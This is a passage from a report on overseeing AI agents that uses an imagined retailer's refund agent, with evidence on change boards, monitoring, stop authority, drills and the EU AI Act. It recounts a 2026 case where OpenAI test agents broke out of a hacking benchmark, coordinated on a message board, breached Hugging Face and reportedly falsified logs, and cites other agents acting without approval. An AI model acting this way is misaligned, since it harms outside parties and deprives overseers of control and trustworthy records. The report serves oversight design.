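People may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of computer code written by AI agents. Each of the 400 reviewers had completed at least ten reviews, so the study could compare their earlier and later decisions. It reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined. Rising approval is not necessarily a fault, because the agents may have improved over the seven months of data, and reviewers may have learned which ones to trust. Declining scrutiny is more worrying for a board that will read many refund requests in the same format.

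### Change boards in British financial firms

The closest precedent with extensive data is the change advisory board, which reviews proposed changes to IT systems, such as a new version of a payments app or a repair to a database. In 2021 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a review of how financial firms managed such changes. The FCA asked 23 firms for figures on their changes in 2019 and the incidents that followed, and obtained full logs from four more. The review covers IT in general and does not deal with AI.

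| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

The overall incident rate is approximate because the FCA gives the number of incidents as 13,767 in one place and nearly 20,000 in another. For a million changes, the rate would be between about 1.4% and 2%.

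Major changes failed more than twice as often as changes in general, even though change boards were one of the main controls on them. Firms call a change "major" because it carries a high risk or could have a large impact, so the boards were dealing with the hardest cases, and the higher failure rate doesn't mean that they made matters worse. People at the FCA's workshops blamed the failures on complexity and on the difficulty of breaking large changes into smaller ones.

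Firms shorten the usual review for emergency changes, yet these changes caused slightly fewer incidents than others. The FCA suggests that staff may have been especially careful, or that an incident was already open for the problem they were fixing. Many emergency changes may also have been small repairs. The figures can't separate these explanations, but they provide no evidence that the full review kept failures down.

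The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board did not reject a single change all year. The FCA questioned whether boards like these provided much assurance, and suggested that many act more as "flight control". Coordinating changes is useful because two teams that alter the same system on the same night can cause trouble even if each change is sound, but it is different from judging whether a change is safe.

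A high approval rate does not prove that a board approves changes without scrutiny. If a board rejected exactly the 3.8% of changes that would fail, it would still approve about 96%. A real board would make mistakes. Suppose 38 of 1,000 changes would fail, and the board catches half of these but also rejects 5% of the sound ones. It would reject 19 bad changes and 48 sound ones, and approve 93% of the total. The failure rate among approved changes would fall from 3.8% to about 2%, but about seven in ten rejections would be mistakes.

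The published failure rate has a similar problem because it covers only changes that went ahead. Suppose a board receives 1,000 proposals and rejects 80, and 35 of the 920 it approves then fail. If all 80 rejected changes would have failed, the board reduced the failure rate from 11.5% to 3.8%. If the 80 were no riskier than the rest, the board did not reduce it. The FCA's figures are consistent with both possibilities.

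A full year without a refusal is harder to defend. The firms averaged almost 3,000 major changes each, and at the average failure rate about 110 of those would have caused an incident. But the board may have persuaded teams to withdraw or repair bad proposals before the meeting, and these would not be counted as refusals.

More encouragingly, the FCA found that firms with governance arrangements more than a year old had a lower proportion of changes that caused incidents. This may be because people need time to learn how a process works and which questions to ask. But the cause could also run the other way, because a firm that suffers a serious failure is likely to replace its arrangements, and its new board would then be linked to failures that came before it. The finding also covers governance as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of a board.

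A board also cannot prevent failures from changes it never sees. Most of the firms did not track changes by their suppliers. Third parties accounted for 18% of all incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2019, and changes by those third parties caused 22% of these third-party incidents. The retailer has the same weakness with the outside model that its refund agent uses.

### Better measures than the approval rate

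The retailer could learn more from how proposals change before approval than from counting approvals and refusals. For example, requiring staff to check the refund agent's payments at weekends too cuts the possible loss by two-thirds, but a count would record that proposal as an approval, the same as one the board approved without scrutiny.

The decision record should therefore keep the original request beside the approved version. Only amendments to a permission, a limit or a check should count, because a board can easily produce others by asking for longer documents. The retailer should also record which requests owners withdraw and why.

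The retailer should compare the agent's failures with the risks the board wrote down before approving it. If the board predicted fraudulent theft claims but the losses came from parcels that carriers had wrongly marked as lost, the board needs someone who understands delivery data.

Internal audit could also test the board with invented requests that contain known faults. For example, a request might ask the board to let an agent that can already pay refunds edit bank details too. If the board approved four out of ten such requests, the directors would learn more from that result than from its overall approval rate. The auditors would have to make sure that no agent received a real permission from an invented request.

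A controlled trial would give better evidence about harm, but it would have to be large. If 3.8% of requests led to a failure without a board, and a board halved that rate, researchers would need about 1,200 requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The retailer handles about 1,200 requests a year in total, so the trial would take two years and leave half the requests, including some of the riskiest, without board review. Several companies could finish a joint trial sooner if they counted failures the same way and excluded permissions that none of them would grant without a review.

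### DORA's case against outside approval

The best-known evidence against change boards comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that Google Cloud now runs. DORA surveys software and IT workers about how their organisations release changes and how well the changes perform, then looks for statistical relationships between the answers. In its 2019 report, DORA concluded that approval by a change board or a senior manager outside the team harmed software delivery. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with lower failure rates.

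DORA's explanation is that slow approval encourages teams to save up changes and release them in large batches. If the retailer's digital team can alter the refund agent only after a fortnightly meeting, it may make twelve edits at once. If refunds then double, the team has to work out which edit was responsible. If it had released them one at a time, it would probably have known the next day. DORA reports that its data supported this link between heavy approval, large releases and failure. It also warns that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals, which makes the next release even slower and larger.

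The FCA's review partly supports DORA's findings, since firms that released smaller changes more often had fewer problems. DORA also favours DevOps, a wider set of practices in which the same people develop and run software and automate much of its release. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps had a slightly higher rate of failed changes, but the FCA drew no firm conclusion from this because its sample was small.

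DORA's survey may hide any benefit of boards, because organisations with fragile systems have more reason to set one up and also have more failures. Suppose a board cuts the share of changes that fail from 10% to 5% at a firm with old, fragile software, while a firm with modern software and no board also has a 5% failure rate. A survey would show no difference between the two firms and so miss the board's effect. Researchers can allow for such differences between firms only if they measure them. Google also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells cloud services for building, testing and releasing software automatically.

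DORA recommends that a colleague other than the author review each change, which preserves the separation of duties that regulators often require. Automated tests run before release, and monitoring catches problems soon afterwards. The board still coordinates teams, improves the process and decides difficult trade-offs between speed and risk. DORA also found that teams performed better when they clearly understood the approval process. The retailer could get some of this benefit with little effort by publishing its form, its deadlines and a few past decisions.

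### Whether the software findings apply to agents

DORA's approach works best when a failure is visible and someone can reverse it. If a new version of a shopping website breaks the checkout page, monitoring detects the fall in sales and an engineer restores the old version. If an agent sends a customer's address to a stalker, no engineer can undo the harm, yet both count as one failure in a failure rate.

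Some failures also affect people outside the organisation, who may never report them. The refund agent might wrongly refuse customers who write poor English. Many would give up, and the retailer would see lower refund costs. Monitoring would not catch this unless someone had thought to look for it, and a colleague in the digital team might not think of it. A board member who handles customers' complaints is more likely to raise it before launch.

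Peer review is less informative for changes to agents than for changes to conventional code. A programmer can work out much of what a code change will do by reading it, but has to test a new agent instruction repeatedly to see its effect.

Permissions also change less often than instructions. The digital team may want to refine the refund agent's instructions every week, so DORA's argument about large batches applies well to them. It applies less to the permission to pay refunds, which the retailer grants once and renews every 90 days. A two-week delay is much less harmful there, and the permission limits how much damage a bad instruction can do.

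Comparing the cost of a review with the loss it might prevent helps to decide which permissions a board should review. Suppose a full review costs £2,000 in staff time and delay, and lowers the chance of a serious failure by one percentage point. It pays for itself only if the failure would cost more than £200,000. Losing the customer database could easily cost that much, unlike a wrong answer about a parcel. Reviewing the refund agent would not pay for itself if the only danger were a £15,000 weekend loss. The review could still be worthwhile because it might reveal a way to leak customer data or lead to tighter limits.

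This supports the way the retailer's charter divides decisions. Moving frequent edits to peer review and automated tests would also be sensible, as long as the payment system enforces the board's limits. The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. IBM's June study concerns agents directly and linked built-in control to 25% fewer incidents, but it does not measure the effects of boards or peer review separately.

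### What companies say about approval in 2026

Surveys of executives can show whether companies are satisfied with their approval processes, but not whether those processes work. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. The questions covered several kinds of AI, including agents. In the survey, 87% said that AI projects needed faster authorisation for their companies to stay competitive. Of that group, 91% also said that the approach to approving, monitoring and controlling AI needed to be more effective, so about 79% of all respondents wanted both.

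Faster authorisation and more effective control are compatible, because software can approve a harmless request or reject a forbidden one in seconds. But few managers would say they wanted slower authorisation or less effective control, so the percentages probably overstate how strongly they feel. Avanade, whose chief executive comments on the results, is a consultancy that sells help with adopting AI.

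The survey also found that 46% of companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems. A comparable figure for companies that moved slowly would show whether speed made a difference.

IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed more than 1,600 chief AI officers and executives with similar jobs for IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026). Three-quarters said that governance, risk or compliance delayed AI-driven action, while 61% said that decision rights over AI were clear and consistently applied.

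The answers don't show whether the delayed actions were safe or would have caused harm, so it is unclear whether the delays were useful. Respondents whose organisations reported the best results from AI were nearly four times as likely as others to say that they could quickly pause, adjust or redirect AI systems without disrupting operations. They were also much more likely to let AI outputs trigger actions automatically. Good controls may have given these organisations the confidence to delegate more, but the organisations may simply have had more money and experience. IBM has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells the products that such organisations buy.

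EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 96% of respondents to a OneTrust survey said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative. That figure is weak evidence of excessive delay, because a company that reviews many agents would probably slow at least one. According to Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026), agentic workflows were the projects that reviews most often slowed, paused or complicated. Nearly half of the respondents had also seen AI systems or agents take unapproved actions in the past year, so some of the extra caution was probably justified. OneTrust sells governance software and benefits if companies see manual review as slow and inadequate.

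The most favourable evidence for review comes from EY's September 2026 survey of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 92% of organisations that put deployments through formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. This would reach the third of the four levels of evidence, since the reviews did more than produce paperwork. But a problem could be anything from a missing form to a serious security flaw, and the formal assurance was not necessarily done by a board. EY also sells assurance services, so it has a direct interest in showing that they find problems.

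In the same survey, 98% of respondents had a formal AI governance policy, but 47% said their organisation had bypassed governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) also gives the 47% figure. EY's February poll of 500 US technology leaders put the share of department-level AI initiatives without formal approval or oversight at 52% (*autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind*, 2026). Both figures concern AI in general and rely on what executives know or are willing to admit.

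Interviews give a plausible reason for some of this. Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026) describes AWS's conversations with 154 executives at 128 organisations, some of which still used review processes designed for six-month IT programmes. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for it. AWS has a commercial interest in this complaint because it sells tools that apply rules automatically, but the complaint matches DORA's account of how outside approval slows work.

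A board can leave an organisation worse off if enough teams bypass it. Suppose the retailer has 100 high-risk requests a year, of which 10% would cause a serious failure without a board and 5% would with one. If every request goes to the board, failures fall from ten to five. Now suppose delays lead departments to launch 40 of the agents in secret, without proper identity, limits or monitoring, and 20% of those fail. The retailer would have three failures among the 60 approved agents and eight among the others. That makes 11 in total, one more than with no board. These rates are invented, but they show why the retailer should count unapproved agents when it judges its board.

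Whether an organisation has a committee is a poor guide to how many incidents it will have. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (IT-Online, 2026) describes an IBM survey of more than 3,200 executives in Europe and the Middle East. Of these, 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% had a dedicated AI committee at that level. Eight in ten said an AI incident had reached the directors or top executives in the past year. An effective committee would want to hear about incidents, so this is not evidence that committees fail. It would be more useful to compare harm in the 26% with harm in similar organisations without a committee.

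EY's later survey, *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), does compare groups, though it looks at controls on running agents. It covers 1,754 senior leaders at organisations that use agents. Only 6% said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. Among organisations that reported an incorrect action by an agent, 77% of this group had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. The group contains at most about 105 organisations, and they assessed their own controls. Such self-assessments can be unreliable. Most of the financial firms that the FCA questioned in 2018 and 2019 called their change management mature, but failed changes remained one of the main causes of disruption.

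## Oversight after approval and the power to stop an agent

The retailer's board has authorised the agent to pay refunds of up to £40 each, with limits of five refunds a minute and £5,000 a day, once a four-week pilot ends. After that, the board will see little of the agent's work. If the agent starts paying false claims at full speed, the retailer can lose £200 a minute until the daily limit blocks further payments or someone turns refunds off.

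### Approving, watching and sampling

A person can approve an action before the agent takes it, watch the agent while it runs, or review a sample of its work afterwards. The board chose prior approval for larger and repeat refunds. This can prevent a wrong payment, but it makes honest customers wait and takes staff time on every case.

Staff can't watch 300 agents at once, so monitoring usually means waiting for an alarm. This can't prevent the first wrong refund, but it may prevent later ones. Reviewing a sample of the agents' work can reveal faults that don't set off alarms, such as tending to refuse customers who write poor English, but staff find these faults only after they have caused harm.

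Suppose the agent pays 200 refunds a day, 1% of them wrongly, and staff read 20 a day chosen at random. If they recognise every wrong refund they read, they have about an 18% chance of catching one on a given day and a 76% chance within a week. In the approval experiment described earlier, people who saw a conventional prompt rejected only 45% of unsafe requests. If the retailer's staff did no better, their chance of catching a wrong refund within a week would fall to 47%.

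A sample must also draw on everything the agent did. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes how the AI developer Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test sessions for cases in which its models had reached real organisations' systems, and disclosed three. Staff found a fourth, from January, only when they examined sessions that the first search had left out. The retailer would make the same mistake if it sampled the refunds its agent paid but none of those the agent refused.

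### From signal to halt

Between a wrong refund and a safe restart there are seven steps, and the retailer needs a name, a time limit and a fallback for each. These invented figures would stop refunds within 14 minutes, for a loss of at most £2,800:

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | If the person or system is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Payment system records every action | At once | Refunds pause if the log stops |
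| Alert | Monitoring software pages the on-call engineer | 3 minutes from the first wrong refund | A separate program checks that the monitor is running |
| Triage | On-call engineer looks into the alarm | 5 minutes | The page goes to the duty manager |
| Escalation | Engineer calls the duty manager and messages both owners | At once, within the same 5 minutes | A deputy on the rota takes the call |
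| Decision | Duty manager or either owner | 5 minutes | Software pauses refunds 10 minutes after the alert |
| Stop | Whoever decided switches off refunds in the payment system | 1 minute | Finance's on-call officer blocks the agent's account |
| Restoration | Both owners, after repeating the tests | No deadline | The agent stays off |

An outsider should be able to reconstruct a refund from the log, which should include the complaint, the records the agent read, the payment it requested, and the model and instructions in use that day. The practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed often valued "decision traces" above ordinary logs because they also show the agent's reasoning steps and tool use. A trace can help explain a strange refund, although a model's written reasoning may omit what actually influenced the decision. The agent should not have permission to edit the log or the trace.

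Alarms are hard to set well. If each of the 300 agents causes one false alarm a month, the on-call engineer gets ten a day. If there is also one real fault a month, about one alarm in 300 is genuine, and an engineer who has dismissed the last 200 will probably dismiss the genuine one too. The retailer should page someone only when waiting until morning would be expensive, and list everything else for the next working day.

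During triage, whether an ambiguous alarm stops the agent depends on what the engineer has to prove. The agent keeps running if she may pause it only when she is sure it is faulty, but stops if she must pause it unless she is sure it is sound. For refunds, requiring the pause is clearly better. At 200 claims a day, a half-hour pause delays about four customers, while a fault could use up the whole daily limit in that time.

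Other agents need a different rule because halting them can cause harm. Finance's agent blocks suspicious refunds, and switching it off would let them all through. Its safe state is to hold every refund until a person has looked at it. Each entry in the register should therefore describe what "stopped" means for that agent and who can stop it.

When the engineer escalates, she should pass on what she saw along with her conclusion. Her guess that the summer sale caused a surge in refunds may be fair, but the duty manager would judge it differently if he knew that most of the money had gone to accounts opened that week.

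### What OpenAI knew, and when

A failure at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shows that an organisation can detect a problem and still not stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym when they went looking for answers outside it and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, cites independent investigators' figures that roughly 1,200 agents were on an improvised message board and that the agents directed about 700 of these at Hugging Face. This is direct evidence about AI agents, but it comes from a developer's internal tests, which ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers.

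The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | The activity continued through June |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
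| 5–6 July | Responders to an outage found that agents had taken control of a shared software service | They shut the service down and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Leaders of the response were unaware of the message board's existence and significance | Tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI had not noticed the attack on Hugging Face | The tests continued |
| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of the attack, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
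| 19 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity in a test, with no known link to Hugging Face | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Investigators found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began wider containment |

OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had earlier announced an attack by an autonomous agent without knowing whose it was. Hugging Face also had to end the attack itself, which took two days from detection, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Tom's Hardware.

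Logging and alerting had partly worked by 27 June. Triage went better than one might expect, because the responders found the message board. Oversight failed at the decision to let the test run, and again when the responders' findings did not reach the leaders who handled the outage eight days later. Raftari calls this pattern "detection without decisive escalation". OpenAI largely concedes the point in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which says that weaknesses in how the company responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

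A test of hacking skill produces suspicious network activity, so the on-call staff may have read the alert as a sign that the test was working. OpenAI has not explained their reasoning in detail, and nothing in its report shows that anyone pressured them to keep the test going. The retailer's duty engineer would face a similar difficulty during a sale, when a jump in refunds is normal.

It is also uncertain whether a halt on 27 June would have protected Hugging Face. The rebuild in July wiped the message board, but agents had created a new one by 8 July, a day after tests resumed. An earlier halt followed by the same kind of restart might have delayed the attack by only a week or two. The decision to restart was probably more important than the decision to halt. By then responders knew that agents had taken over a shared service, and a review of everything staff had seen since May would have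 shown that the outage was part of a larger problem.

Stopping the models also took more than one decision. OpenAI began ending the tests on 19 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible. It ended training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found another version from the same family and shut that down on 29 July. A retailer with 300 agents could have a smaller version of this problem if a copy of the refund agent were still running on a test server.

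#### How independent the record is

Nearly all of this rests on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they spent six days in all on OpenAI's premises, studying the models' behaviour. They did not assess which managers knew what. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, while the version of the report on Redwood's site gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the May sighting.

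In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published its own brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief draws on the two companies' disclosures and METR's work, so it is a second analysis of much the same evidence. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's finding that monitoring and response failed, as did network isolation and credential handling.

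*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until a July audit. In OpenAI's own account, that understanding came from an alert on 19 July and the investigation that followed. "Audit" may just mean that investigation, but a reader could take it to mean that a scheduled inspection caught the problem, and OpenAI does not describe one.

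#### The thirty-minute rule

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's monitoring system pages staff at any hour, and they are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building software to end a test if nobody answers the page, and says it will specify more clearly who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Other pauses followed at OpenAI and elsewhere.

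OpenAI says its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. They were not running on these tests at the time. The claim is plausible, but the comparison favors the monitors because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from this incident. A page would also have helped only if it got a better response than the alert of 27 June did.

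A 30-minute deadline would be too long for the refund agent, which can reach its daily limit in 25 minutes. Each organisation has to base its own deadline on how fast its agent can do damage.

### When people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to check an automated system's proposals less carefully before accepting them. Approval fatigue is the loss of care after many similar requests. Both can weaken any step that relies on a person's judgement, and there is some direct evidence of both from work with AI agents.

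The approval experiment measured people's errors on individual decisions, not their fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate*, the study in which code reviewers' scrutiny declined with experience, comes closer to measuring fatigue.

Adding a second approver would double the staff time but still let many unsafe refunds through. In the approval experiment, 55% of unsafe refunds got through with a conventional prompt. If two people each missed that share and their mistakes were unrelated, about 30% would get past both. The true figure would probably be between 30% and 55%, because both people would see the same screen and the same convincing story, and each would know that the other was checking.

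The retailer could test how carefully its staff check claims by mixing invented bad ones into the queue. If the approver catches 24 out of 40, her catch rate is 60%, give or take 15 percentage points. The payment system must recognise the invented claims so that approving one doesn't send money. Staff should know that the queue includes such claims, which also gives them a reason to expect something wrong. If the catch rate drops in the last two hours of a shift, shorter shifts will help more than another reminder to be vigilant.

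Some agents have nobody to respond when an alarm sounds. Elsayed and Jones interviewed ten experts, including governance practitioners, at companies expanding their use of agents. Practitioners were "terrified" of agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to stop them. The paper describes its method in one sentence, which doesn't explain how the researchers chose the interviewees or what they asked. It also thanks the governance experts at Credo AI, the researchers' employer, for informing the empirical work, which suggests that some interviewees may have been colleagues. The interviews show that specialists worry about agents without a reachable owner, but the paper doesn't estimate how many agents lack one.

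In its survey of 370 executives, about 80% rated safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of audit trails. The paper reports only that 40% called human oversight of high-impact decisions highly critical. That figure leaves out the "critical" answers, which makes it look low beside the other two, so the survey doesn't show that executives trust software more than people.

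The retailer can at least test whether its own safety owners are reachable by calling them at random times. If Joan Pryce and Martin Hale each answer nine calls in ten, and their absences are unrelated, at least one of them should answer 99% of the time. The figure will be lower if they tend to be unavailable together, for example because both attend the company's Christmas party.

### Who may stop the agent

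Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control from institutional control, which people often conflate. Technical control is the ability to stop a system, while institutional control requires particular people to have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. The refund agent could have a working off switch and still run all night because the duty manager thinks he needs Pryce's permission to use it.

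The technical means of stopping the agent has to come first. Thoughtworks advises companies to have a stop mechanism that the agent cannot rewrite. At the retailer, that mechanism belongs in the payment system, where the agent can only submit requests. The digital team also has to decide what happens to refunds already in the queue and to tasks the agent has handed to other agents.

The charter lets either owner, or the duty manager out of hours, halt the agent without anyone's consent. It could also let any customer service employee pause refunds for 30 minutes, since a clerk may be the first to hear from a customer who received three refunds for one parcel. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the precedent of the "andon cord" in Toyota's factories, which any worker may pull to stop the line without punishment. Some clerks will pause refunds needlessly, but that delays a few customers' refunds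 by half an hour, and the clerk's manager can see from the log whether it is happening too often.

Written triggers make the decision easier on a bad night. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them to stock exchanges' trading halts, which take effect at a price level fixed in advance. For the refund agent, software could pause payments automatically if:

- refunds in any ten minutes exceed three times the usual number for that hour
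- a payment goes anywhere except the original payment method
- the log stops arriving
- nobody has cleared or confirmed an alert within ten minutes

People also need to be free to stop the agent for unlisted reasons. If the duty manager could act only on listed triggers, he would have to leave the agent running during any new kind of fraud.

#### Commercial pressure

A fallback team protects the authority to stop an agent better than a strongly worded charter does. A halt is easy to support in February, but in the week before Christmas staff would have to take over 200 claims a day, which at six minutes each would need 20 hours of work. If the retailer has not arranged for anyone to do that work, the queue will distract the duty manager from the fraud.

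After a halt, managers come under pressure to restart the agent. Pausing refunds for an hour is easy to defend, but by the next morning the sales director will want to know why they are still off. The retailer's rules require both owners to approve the restart, so Pryce cannot give in to that pressure on her own. Before signing, they should know what caused the fault, repeat the tests the faulty agent would have failed, and ask everyone who handled an earlier alarm whether this one looks familiar. If they can't find the cause, or want different limits, the decision should go back to the board. The agent could then restart at the pilot's limit of £500 a day.

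Safety owners also need protection after they stop an agent. The most convincing evidence that they really have the authority to do so would be a case in which someone used it, turned out to be wrong, and suffered no harm to their career.

### A drill for the refund agent

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop authority that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". They reason from older fields and do not measure whether drills reduce losses from AI agents. The case for drills is still strong because they take little effort and often reveal very simple faults.

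The retailer could hold its first drill on a Sunday evening. The fraud team uses accounts that the retailer controls to send the agent false complaints written so that it will pay them. The refunds are £1 each and go out at five a minute. Two directors and the payment provider know the date, but the people on duty do not. The digital team disables the automatic pause for the evening because it would hide how long people take to stop the agent. An internal auditor records the times and ends the exercise after an hour if nobody else has.

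The result might look like this:

| What the auditor measures | Target | Invented result | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong refund to alert | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | The alarm checks totals only every two minutes |
| Alert to first response | 5 minutes | 11 minutes | The engineer's phone was on silent |
| Response to decision | 5 minutes | 9 minutes | The duty manager rang Pryce for permission |
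| Decision to last payment | 1 minute | 6 minutes | Refunds already in the queue still went out |
| Total | 14 minutes | 30 minutes | |

With real £40 refunds, the agent would have reached its £5,000 limit five minutes before anyone stopped it. The limit would have capped the retailer's loss at nearly twice the planned £2,800. None of the four delays would be expensive to fix. The most useful finding is the duty manager's call to Pryce. The charter already gave the duty manager the authority to stop the agent, but he either didn't know that or didn't believe it.

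The auditor should also check that the log was complete, that no other agent stopped by accident, and that waiting customers reached a person. The following week, both owners could rehearse the restart using only the records from the drill.

A second drill would run with the automatic pause switched back on and nobody answering. It should start at 23:35. If the daily limit resets at midnight, an undetected fault could pay out £5,000 before midnight and another £5,000 by 00:25, which the board did not account for in its weekend estimate. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period would prevent the second payout.

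Four drills a year are too few to estimate an average response time reliably. The retailer should treat each delay as a fault to repair, then repeat the drill after it changes the rota or the payment system. It also shouldn't reward a team for the number of stops, since that would encourage needless ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider it more informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge.

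The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It adds that stopping one incident does not guarantee that people could stop more capable systems. The same caution applies to a drill, which tests the people and the switch against an agent that does not try to avoid being stopped. The retailer would have to test again after changing the model.

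### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which covers AI in general, will require some deployers to have part of this arrangement. Under Article 26, deployers of "high-risk" systems will have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.

For an agent, competence would mean that the overseer can recognise a bad decision, and training would mean that she has practised responding to one. Authority would include the power to halt the agent. Support would include enough time, a working alarm and an engineer she can reach by phone. An employee who approves 400 cases a shift and cannot pause the system would struggle to meet that description.

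Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a serious enough risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 14, which covers how providers design these systems, requires that overseers be able to interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. It also explicitly mentions automation bias.

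The Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Article 26 sets no response time and requires no drills, so a company could appoint a well-trained overseer who is unavailable when the agent fails. The article also doesn't cover every agent because, as Thoughtworks notes, the duties depend on how the law classifies the system and on the organisation's role. The high-risk list includes uses such as selecting job applicants and judging people's creditworthiness. It doesn't include refunds for late parcels, so Article 26 would probably not cover the agent on the retailer's Irish website, but it would cover an agent that screened applicants for its Dublin warehouse.

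These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A company that starts using a hiring agent this autumn will have more than a year before Article 26 requires it to assign someone to oversee the agent.

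## Incident review and personal consequences

Suppose that one Sunday evening in the refund agent's third month, the duty manager switches off refunds after the agent has paid £4,600 to people whose parcels had arrived safely. By Monday the digital team wants to repair the agent, customer service wants it running again, and the finance director wants to know who was at fault. The retailer has to find out what happened before it can respond well to any of them.

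### Evidence, causes and repairs

The digital team would probably start by editing the agent's instructions, which could overwrite the version the agent was using when it made the payments. Before any repairs, internal audit should copy the payment log, the instructions, the model's version number, the permissions in force and any staff messages about the alarm. It should also ask the carriers for their delivery scans, which they may not keep for long. The agent's own account of its actions is not a safe substitute for these records. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a separate system to record what each agent does, and note, citing the UN panel, that OpenAI's agents falsified their activity logs in July.

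Raftari grades evidence about the 2026 incidents in three levels. The top level is attributable evidence from the parties to an incident, technical reports, regulators or standards bodies. The second is reputable reporting that names its source, and the third is unverified claims, including anything found only in an AI-generated answer. The retailer's investigators may well ask an AI system to summarise thousands of log entries. Under this scheme, they could use the summary to decide where to look, but not to establish what the agent did.

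The scheme is less suited to an internal review because it would give Joan Pryce's explanation of her own decision the same grade as the payment log. Investigators should give more weight to records from before the loss than to explanations given afterwards.

They also need to search every refund since launch and the claims the agent refused. Raftari concluded from Anthropic's incomplete first search that finding nothing is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that its records were complete and its search was sensitive enough. The retailer can do a simple check by running its search without details of the Sunday payments and seeing whether it finds them.

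Investigators will learn more by asking why nothing stopped the payments at each step than by concluding that a fraudster deceived the agent, which may be true but gives the retailer nothing to fix. The payment system may have had no check against the carriers' scans, for example, or the fraud team may never have tested this kind of claim.

The retailer should repair permissions without waiting to settle who was at fault. The access team can block the type of claim that caused the loss, then check the register for other agents with the same weakness. Each repair needs an owner and a date. A month later, someone should resubmit the false claim to check that it still fails.

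### Telling the people affected

An organisation that has harmed outsiders often has to tell them before it fully understands what happened. European and British data protection law normally requires a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and allows it to supply the details in stages. Fraudulent refunds that exposed no personal data would fall outside this rule, so the retailer would have to decide when to tell the payment provider and the carriers.

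OpenAI faced a similar decision after one of its agents broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
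| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending breaks into the portal | 0 |
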